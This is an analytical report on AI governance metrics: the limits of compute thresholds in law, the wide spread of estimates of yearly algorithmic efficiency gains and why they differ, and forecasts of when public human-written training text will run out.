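The weights w and v would reflect how much each kind of compute improves performance. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in inference compute would count as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. This combined measure would probably track capability more closely, but it would be awkward to write into law because training compute is fixed once training ends, while inference compute varies with each request. A model could be below the threshold when it answers a simple question and above it when a customer leaves it to work overnight. Regulators could use the largest amount of inference compute a developer offers to customers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can exceed that amount.

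Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that improvements after pretraining could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggested that regulators set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future gains. But they doubted that such improvements would let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Anthropic's 2026 models are some evidence against that view, since several advanced the frontier with no more than 10^26 FLOP. They don't refute it, because the largest known run used only about ten times that much.

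Defenders of the threshold mainly reply that it is only a first filter, and that an imperfect filter is acceptable if officials can correct its mistakes. The AI Act allows corrections in both directions. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, training data, number of users and other criteria.

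The compute threshold, meant as a filter, may end up determining how most models are classified. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the 10^25 line will matter more than the word "presumption" in the Act suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff. Contesting the presumption takes a developer time and money. Officials can designate a smaller model only if they notice it, and its developer has no duty to notify them based on compute alone.

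Other triggers could catch some of the models that a compute threshold misses. Capability tests measure risk more directly, but they come later, and a model may do poorly only because the testers prompted it badly. Heim and Koessler therefore favor using these tests after the compute filter or alongside it. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users to find the models with the widest reach. The AI Act already presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market.

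A test of company size would avoid the question of what counts as a separate model, because the duties would apply to the developer and everything it builds. It could also cover models that a company never releases. California's current law, SB 53, uses a revenue test for its heavier duties. The new bill, SB 27, would use a test based partly on research spending, which would also cover rich laboratories without products. Either test would cover only a handful of large developers at first, and neither would cover a small company that used efficient algorithms to train a dangerous model cheaply. A compute threshold is also weakest in that case, so neither it nor a company-size test is a good substitute for capability tests of smaller models.

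## How fast do algorithms improve, and why do estimates differ so widely?

The compute needed to train a model of a given capability has probably fallen several-fold each year, but published estimates of the annual reduction range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the lead author of two major studies of algorithmic progress, guessed in 2026 that the reduction is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Ho warned that this guess could change from day to day.

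Estimates differ partly because the data are poor, but also because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean several different quantities. A regulator who uses the wrong one can be off by a factor of ten or more, even if the study behind it is sound.

### Two ways to measure progress from released models

The simpler method starts with a fixed capability, such as a score of 50 on a benchmark, and tracks the least compute any developer has needed to reach it. The models in this example are invented.

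| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | New low for a score of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 10^25 | 51 | Yes |
| B | July 2024 | 2 × 10^25 | 60 | No, it took more compute than A |
| C | January 2025 | 2 × 10^24 | 50 | Yes |
| D | July 2025 | 10^24 | 44 | No, it scored below 50 |
| E | January 2026 | 4 × 10^23 | 52 | Yes |

For two record-setting models released t years apart,

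gain per year = (earlier compute ÷ later compute)^(1/t)

Compute fell 25-fold in the two years from A to E, so the gain is fivefold a year. With real models, researchers fit a line through all the record-setters and repeat this at several scores. Few models set records at any one score, so one unusual model can change the estimate. If A's developer had wasted compute and used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimated gain from A to E would be 11-fold a year, even though E would be no more efficient.

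Comparing two real models can give an absurd estimate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that this pair implies an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, per year.

The other method fits one equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used

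capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the software, meaning algorithms and data together. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can cut ln(training compute) by Δb/k and still reach the same capability, so

gain per year = e^(Δb/k)

They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share the same training methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, which gives an algorithmic gain of about sixfold a year.

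This method uses more of the available data, but the result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only 12 models. The estimated gain was four- to fivefold for two Llama generations and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 had a lower k, meaning extra compute seemed to help less, so the equation assigned more of the progress to software. Across the three generations, the range was 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

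### What the studies found

Early work covered image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and let the efficiency of parameters and data improve with each calendar year. Tadepalli (2026) reports their result in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*: the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to threefold, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.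 The *International AI Safety Report*'s figure of 2 to 6 times a year appears to be the same interval rounded, so it doesn't count as independent support. With updated data, the interval widens to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

The highest estimate comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher tracked the least compute needed to reach each of 12 scores on an index of ten benchmarks, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median reduction in compute was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was close to 60-fold. Reductions at individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A critic on LessWrong suspected that two models known for heavy use of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had inflated the results. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold but the median didn't change, which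 makes the median the safer figure. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models instead of the compute needed to train them. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of getting a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which probably sell close to cost because any company can host them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about threefold a year.

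| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute to predict text equally well | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, fitted equation | Training compute for a given capability | 6× | 1–50× (across three Llama generations) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, least-compute method | Training compute for a given capability | 10× | 2–400× (across estimates) |
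| Scher | Training compute to match an earlier model | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around an overall view of 20×) |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Cost of running a model, after adjustments | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (90%, science questions) |
| Ho's best guess | All training compute, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The two figures near threefold agree only by coincidence. Training a small model for much longer than usual improves inference efficiency, because the resulting model is cheap to run, but worsens training efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes most of the fall in inference costs to distillation, in which developers train small models on the output of larger ones.

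Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. Tadepalli combines four of them into a 2.5-fold gain per year, with half the weight on falling inference prices and the rest split among studies of language-model training and image recognition. That weighting suits a paper about how much research AI systems could do with a fixed stock of chips, where inference matters most. A regulator can't use the same average to predict how much compute next year's models will need for training.

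### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher measured how fast other developers can match a capability after one developer has reached it. Progress at the frontier, by contrast, is the amount of compute that new methods save a developer trying to reach a capability nobody has reached before. Measuring this directly would require training an enormous model with last year's methods, so researchers train smaller models with those methods and extrapolate.

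Catching up to a capability level is probably faster than reaching it first. The first developer may have spent more compute than necessary, and others learn from its success that the level is achievable. Some of its methods leak, and its model can produce training data for later ones.

Distillation can make the difference very large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from, for 3% of the training compute. If a developer trains a large model with 10^25 FLOP and then uses its answers to train an equally capable small model with 10^23 FLOP, the least-compute method gives a 100-fold gain, because analysts usually count only the small model's own training. But training both models took 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, so distillation did not reduce the compute needed to reach the capability for the first time.

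Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore excluded known distilled models from their main analysis, though developers don't always disclose distillation. Scher included them, reasoning that existing models will normally be available to help train new ones. Both choices are reasonable because the studies address different questions. Officials should count distillation when estimating how soon a small company could reproduce a dangerous capability, and for that purpose Scher's median of 16-fold is a better guide than threefold. They should leave it out when estimating how soon the leading lab will reach a new capability.

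The rate of catching up may differ from one leading model to another. Scher's critic argued for separate rates for matching an inefficient model, such as Grok 3, and matching an efficient one. Forecasters can't yet calculate these rates properly because they lack compute data for enough closed models.

### Better data, post-training and tests

If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to explain by design alone, since the two models are broadly similar. Much of the difference may come from better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that remains after accounting for compute.

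Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, on budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At the largest budget, switching from 2019's text to 2025's made training 12 times as efficient, while switching to 2025's recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. This is far less than the 44-fold that a forecaster would get by multiplying the separate gains.

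These results may not apply to frontier models. The largest runs used about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's compute, and the tests were relatively easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Strict filtering, which helps a small model, can leave a large model with too little text. Patel and Han also didn't study synthetic data or text from paid experts, which companies spend heavily on.

A cheap reproduction of GPT-2 gives a similar result. Nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing. The original had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code that uses the chips better, and 8-fold from data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold,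 or about 1.9-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess, but the total is a useful check because GPT-2's score is a fixed target and both costs are known.

Post-training can bias an estimate in either direction. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, so it missed gains such as those from reasoning. Another Epoch AI analysis found that reasoning improved early reasoning models' scores on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Scher's benchmark scores reflect post-training, but the compute figures mostly exclude the compute used for it, which makes recent models look more efficient than they are. Scher thinks the omission is small for most models in the sample, which ended in 2025. It will matter more as reinforcement learning uses more compute.

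Reasoning also moves some of the cost from training to use. Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba, released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better on tests than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that training efficiency improved about 40-fold a year. But it generated so many tokens before answering that it cost more to run. This extra cost grows with use, so it matters more to a company serving millions of customers than to someone who needs only a few answers.

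Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions sometimes end up in the training data. Either can raise a model's score more than it improves the model's other work, so the compute needed for a given score falls faster than the compute needed for a given level of usefulness. Ho makes only a small allowance for this because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

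### Gains that grow with compute

All the observational estimates above assume, at least roughly, that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with old and new methods and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

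The researchers first changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) or the way a model represents word order. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch to a new basic design, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate results gives 21.7-fold. At this scale, the gains were far smaller than the 22,000-fold improvement that the 2024 study found between 2012 and 2023.

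They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains changed with scale. Most did not, but the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers grew. LSTMs were the leading design for language models before 2017, and nearly all current language models use Transformers. Loss can't fall below a certain floor, because text is never fully predictable. The loss above that floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for modern Transformers, where C is training compute.

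These exponents imply that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with C. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Within the range of the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

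| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
| All other changes included | 2.6× |

The gains in the first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with compute. This would explain how researchers could measure steady progress even if new ideas arrived irregularly. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and made no other algorithmic changes since, its advantage over an LSTM would still have grown every year as they used more compute. A study that compared new models with old ones would have counted this growth as algorithmic progress.

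The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on which models are compared. For example, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs. The same series shows no progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays constant at twofold.

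The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold. Over 11 years, these totals correspond to a narrower range of 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year, but they assume that the curves keep the same shape far beyond the experiments. Researchers also know much less about tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM could shrink the gap. The study's estimate has also changed between versions. Tadepalli cites an earlier total of 6,930-fold for the same years, about twice the current one.

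The experiments also left out post-training and improvements in data. Ho finds better data a more convincing explanation for recent progress than scale, because capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Anthropic's 2026 models are consistent with that explanation.

On the other hand, the study may understate how many gains depend on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Tillman suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at larger scales, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reward it, but nobody has measured this well.

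If Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues are broadly right, a small developer gains much less from new algorithms than a large one. They estimate that total progress at 10^16 FLOP may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. Measured progress would also slow if training compute stopped growing. That weakens the case for lowering a legal threshold on a fixed schedule, and for forecasts that treat compute and algorithms as independent. Tillman suggests that larger training runs may enable methods that don't work at today's scale, so past rates could also prove too low.

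### Labs with unequal software

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a more basic flaw in the 2024 study. The study's equation assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given date. But some labs have better algorithms and data than others, and labs consider this when deciding how much compute to use.

Suppose two labs release equally good models in the same month. One has excellent software and uses 10^25 FLOP, while the other has poor software and uses 5 × 10^25. In an equation that assumes equal software, the extra compute appears to have had no effect. The equation will then underestimate how much compute contributed to progress over the years and overestimate how much algorithms did. If the labs with the best software also use the most compute, it will instead overestimate the contribution of compute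 and underestimate that of algorithms.

Whitfill tested the size of this bias with simulated data in which software efficiency grew 45% a year. The standard method gave an estimate of only 16.5% a year when software quality and training set size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much software quality varies between labs, which Whitfill had to assume.

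Experiments suggest that the 2024 study's estimate could be far too high. When researchers hold the software fixed and add training data, the part of the loss that depends on data falls with an exponent of about 0.37, compared with only 0.04 in the study's equation. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so the study may have overstated the logarithmic growth rate about ninefold. Dividing that rate by nine would reduce a gain of 2.7-fold a year to about 1.1-fold.

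Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and it is probably too drastic. The 2024 study attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in its data. Patel and Han avoided this bias by setting the compute budgets themselves, and still found a gain of 1.57-fold a year with very small models. Ho agrees that the criticism is potentially devastating but still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods point to it. The agreement between methods is only modestly reassuring, since most of them use data on released models and could share the same bias.

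Anthropic's 2026 models used modest compute, as one would expect if labs with better software need less. This suggests that the bias now makes progress look too fast.

### What data from the labs would settle

Tadepalli calculates that, in one economic model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. The labs could greatly reduce this uncertainty because they can run experiments at scales that outside researchers can't afford.

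The most useful evidence would come from paired runs, in which each lab trains models with its current recipe and with one from, say, two years ago, using the same set of compute budgets. Running both recipes on both old and new training data would separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Because the lab would set the budgets in advance, its choice of compute couldn't bias the result the way it does in Whitfill's example.

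Suppose the new recipe performs as well with 10^21 FLOP as the old one does with 4 × 10^21, and as well with 10^23 FLOP as the old one does with 1.6 × 10^24. The gain over two years is then fourfold at the smaller scale and 16-fold at the larger one, or twofold and fourfold a year. From these results, a forecaster would know that the gain grows with compute, and roughly how fast. If the gain were fourfold at both scales, the forecaster could use a single rate for both.

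Such runs would be cheap for a large developer. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, training one model at each of four budgets from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP would cost about $780,000. Doing this for both recipes on both sets of data would cost about $3.1 million, less than 1% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The developer should also try different model sizes at each budget, since the best size can differ between recipes, and this would make the total several times higher.

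Labs may already have many of the results, because they routinely test new methods on small models before using them in large ones. Hernandez and Brown noted in 2020 that training efficiency is "a meaningful slice of the learning curves that all experiments generate", and hoped that reporting it would become a norm. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers" of about 1.2-fold to 10-fold, and guessed that progress had reached about fourfold a year. A list of these multipliers would be less useful than paired runs, because the gains overlap. Companies may also include gains from keeping larger clusters running efficiently, which an outsider would already have counted under hardware.

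Post-training needs a separate comparison. A lab could apply its old and new post-training methods to copies of one pretrained model, then report the gains on tests and all the compute used. That total should include the compute for any larger model that generated training data. Reinforcement learning works poorly on very small models, so these experiments would have to be larger and more expensive than the cheapest pretraining runs.

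Labs would need common rules. A company that wanted to exaggerate its progress could tune the old recipe badly, and one that wanted to appear slow could leave out its best new method. A regulator could guard against poor tuning by requiring the old recipe to reproduce results that the company had recorded at the time. Loss figures from different companies are comparable only if the companies test on the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. Capability tests would need questions that none of the labs had trained on.

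Better records of ordinary training runs would help too. If every lab confidentially supplied the release date, total compute and test scores of its models, a statistician could estimate software quality separately for each lab instead of assuming it is the same at all of them. Public data are too patchy for this, as Costa's audit showed. Even complete records would have gaps that only experiments can fill, because no lab trains a flagship model with methods it knows to be out of date.

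## How much training data is left?

If the largest training sets keep growing as they have since 2024, developers will have used all the suitable public text by about 2030. The standard estimate of the supply is 300 trillion tokens, nearly seven times the 45 trillion in what was apparently the largest disclosed dataset in July 2026. But the estimate counts the same text several times, doesn't account for whether developers have permission to use it, and excludes text written by AI, so it is a poor guide to when a shortage would slow AI progress.

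### Where 300 trillion comes from

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the data stock, which is the amount of human-written public text that developers could use for training, adjusted for quality and repetition. They began with the size of Google's search index:

raw stock = number of pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

The 2024 paper "Will we run out of data?" estimates that the indexed web holds about 440 trillion tokens of text, based on 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token. Simulating the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages, which could be between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion.

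Much of this text is low quality. From experiments with filtered web pages, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use 10 to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. They also assumed that training on the same text several times has the same effect as training once on three to five times as much text. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion, and multiplying by four to account for repetition gives 400 trillion, the figure in the full paper's projections. The headline figure is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

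The supply of unique usable text is therefore only about 75 to 100 trillion tokens. A regulator who compared a company's count of unique tokens with the headline figure would overestimate the supply three- or fourfold.

Other estimates of the raw text fall on both sides of 510 trillion tokens. The same researchers estimate that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, holds about 130 trillion tokens. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) puts it at 100 trillion or more. The archive covers only part of the web. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes its main crawl engineer as saying it is "absolutely not true" that the archive contains everything. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from the number of internet users that people have put about 3,100 trillion tokens online, including posts that search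 engines can't reach.

The date when developers will have used the whole stock follows from its size and the growth of datasets:

years left = ln(stock ÷ largest dataset) / ln(yearly growth)

Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. If the largest dataset had grown 2.5-fold a year from then on, it would have reached 300 trillion tokens in mid-2027, about 3.3 years later (ln 20 / ln 2.5). Villalobos and colleagues give a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Their median is later partly because they started from 10 trillion tokens and allowed for slower growth in compute.

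The date when training data runs out is less uncertain than the size of the stock, because training datasets grow exponentially. If they grow 2.5-fold a year, a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens would last only two and a half years longer than one of 100 trillion. New writing adds little to the stock, since the researchers estimate that public text grows by 0 to 10% a year.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

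*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the forecast, predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text in 2024. It estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that high-quality data was roughly half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers.

Two findings then changed the estimate. Other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Experiments with training on repeated text multiplied it by another two to five. The headline figure rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. If the amount of text used in training grows 2.5-fold a year, a 30-fold larger stock lasts 3.7 years longer, which explains almost all of the change in the projected date of exhaustion.

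The 2022 forecast was right about demand for data. Llama 3's dataset was larger than the forecast's estimate of all high-quality text, and it appeared in the year that stock was forecast to run out. The forecast was wrong about which text developers could use, and the 2024 estimate could be wrong in the same way. The 2022 researchers were less worried about a shortage than their forecast run-out date suggests. An internal poll gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

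### Why data needs grow more slowly than compute

For a fixed amount of compute, a developer gets the best standard model by using about 20 tokens per parameter. This is called compute-optimal training. If D is the number of tokens, the model has D/20 parameters, and the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a total compute of

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The amount of data needed therefore grows with the square root of compute. A developer with 100 times as much compute needs only ten times as much text, and if compute grows fivefold each year, data needs to grow 2.2-fold each year.

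By this formula, a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, would need 58 trillion tokens. A run that needed 400 trillion tokens would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, it would reach that size in early 2029. If it grew 1.8-fold a year, as the known record runs have since mid-2025, it would take until 2033.

Many developers train on more text than the formula's optimum, a practice known as overtraining, because a small model trained for longer costs less to run. If a developer keeps compute fixed and uses five times as many tokens per parameter, total tokens rise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that fivefold overtraining would bring full use of the stock forward to 2027, and that 100-fold overtraining would have brought it forward to 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama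 3 about tenfold. No developer is known to have disclosed a dataset near 300 trillion tokens in 2025.

Overtraining is harder to measure in mixture-of-experts models. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, an open-weight model from June 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion at a time. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, which is about 730 per active parameter, far above 20, but only 22 per parameter overall.

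Developers could also train ever larger models on a fixed amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to as much as 100 times more compute before progress levelled off, so developers could keep improving models for some time after using all the text.

### How the forecast compares with recent datasets

The table lists some of the largest datasets that developers disclosed between 2024 and mid-2026.

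| Model | Release | Tokens (trillions) | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 | Language |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 | Language |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | about 40 | Text, images and video |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | more than 32 | Language |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | more than 35 | Language |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | 45 | Text, images, audio and video |

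The record number of training tokens grew threefold in 27 months, or about 1.6-fold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, it would have reached 118 trillion by July 2026. Nearly all the growth came in the first year, and the two language models from 2026 were trained on about as many tokens as Qwen3.

Figures for the size of training datasets are inconsistent. Meta said that Llama 4's training mixture contained more than 30 trillion tokens, while Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that number appears to come from an estimate of the model's compute rather than a disclosure.

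The leading closed developers rarely publish token counts, so their datasets could be much larger. They also have far more compute. Meituan's disclosed figures imply that LongCat-2.0 took about 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's total. A plateau in open-weight developers' token counts could mean either that good text is running short or that they have found better ways to use their compute.

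The date depends heavily on the growth rate a forecaster chooses. Epoch AI puts the long-run growth of language datasets at 3.7-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold in the 2024 forecast. The next table shows when the largest dataset, growing steadily from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, would equal the stock.

| Data stock | 1.6-fold growth a year | 2.5-fold | 3.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2028 | 2026 | 2025 |
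| 300 trillion tokens | 2030 | 2027 | 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 2033 | 2028 | 2027 |

The disclosed datasets have already ruled out the fastest path for open-weight developers. Nobody outside the closed developers can say which column is closest for them.

### How far repetition can stretch the stock

An epoch is one complete pass through a dataset. After too many epochs, a model starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four epochs were almost as good as new text, and that further repetition soon added little. Their results are the basis for the three- to fivefold gain in the 2024 forecast. But they used at most 178 billion unique tokens, according to a comment on *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*. That is about a two-hundredth of LongCat-2.0's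 dataset.

Repeating data too many times can also make a model worse. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model with 150 million parameters trained on 75 million tokens. The model's loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes through the data and then rose steadily. Altering the text during training delayed this rise. Replacing 15% of the tokens with random ones reduced the lowest loss from 4.015 to 3.841, and the best combination of methods, which included training the model to predict some text backwards, reduced it to 3.805.

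Stronger regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, seems to help more. A common form, weight decay, keeps parameters small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined better-tuned regularization with larger models and ensembles, in which several models make predictions together. The standard recipe would have needed an estimated 5.17 times as much data to do equally well, even with unlimited compute.

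Diffusion language models offer another way to learn more from the same text. They learn by filling in randomly hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so each pass presents the text differently. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary one trained on 1.5 billion.

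Much of diffusion's advantage may come from comparing it with a weak version of ordinary training. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the advantage in a model with 257 million parameters, where diffusion had a loss of 3.60 and ordinary training 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, diffusion had a loss of 3.48 and ordinary training 3.42. Diffusion losses are upper bounds, so this small gap doesn't prove that ordinary training was better, but diffusion's large advantage had gone. Xu and colleagues then also hid random words during ordinary training. On top of the strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much unique data.

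The last column below converts each gain into extra time before developers use the whole stock, if datasets grow 2.5-fold a year.

| Method | Equivalent increase in unique text | Unique tokens in the test | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger regularization, larger models and ensembles | 5.17× | 200 million | 1.8 years |
| Diffusion instead of ordinary training | more than 3× | 500 million | at least 1.2 years |
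| Hidden words added to strong weight decay | 1.3× | 200–400 million | 3 months |

Forecasters shouldn't multiply these gains together, because Xu and colleagues' results suggest that regularization and diffusion partly solve the same problem. The tests were also very small. LongCat-2.0's dataset is 70,000 times larger than the one in the diffusion comparison, and nobody knows whether the gains are as large at that scale.

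Repeating data also takes extra time and compute. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, found that the best results could require an impractical number of training steps. These steps must run one after another, so a developer can't always finish sooner by buying more chips. Diffusion models need extra compute for both training and use.

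### New data that people didn't write

Developers can easily generate more text than people write. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day could write twice as much, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Synthetic text already makes up a large part of some training sets. Arcee AI trained *Trinity Large* on 17 trillion tokens from a collection for which more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens were generated. According to Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, 6.5 trillion of these synthetic tokens were web text, and most of the rest were code or text in various languages.

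One common way to get more training data is to have a model rewrite web pages, for example by turning a rambling post into a clear explanation. This can make usable text that a filter would have discarded, and it gives the model being trained the same facts in different words. But a rewritten page usually contains few facts beyond those in the original or those the rewriting model had already learned. Ten versions of a page are therefore less useful than ten different pages, though how much less is unknown for datasets of trillions of tokens.

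Training repeatedly on AI output can also make a model's writing more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that mixing in human text reduces the problem. In 2024 they thought synthetic data had reliably improved capabilities only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers.

Reinforcement learning can use checks on a model's answers to decide which attempts to reward. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining a model on 15.5 trillion tokens and then using reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. If a developer has a million tasks and a model tries each one 100 times, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt, it will generate a trillion tokens. Doubling the number of attempts would double the tokens without adding any new problems. The scarce inputs for this kind of training are varied tasks and reliable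 ways to check the answers, and estimates of public text don't measure either.

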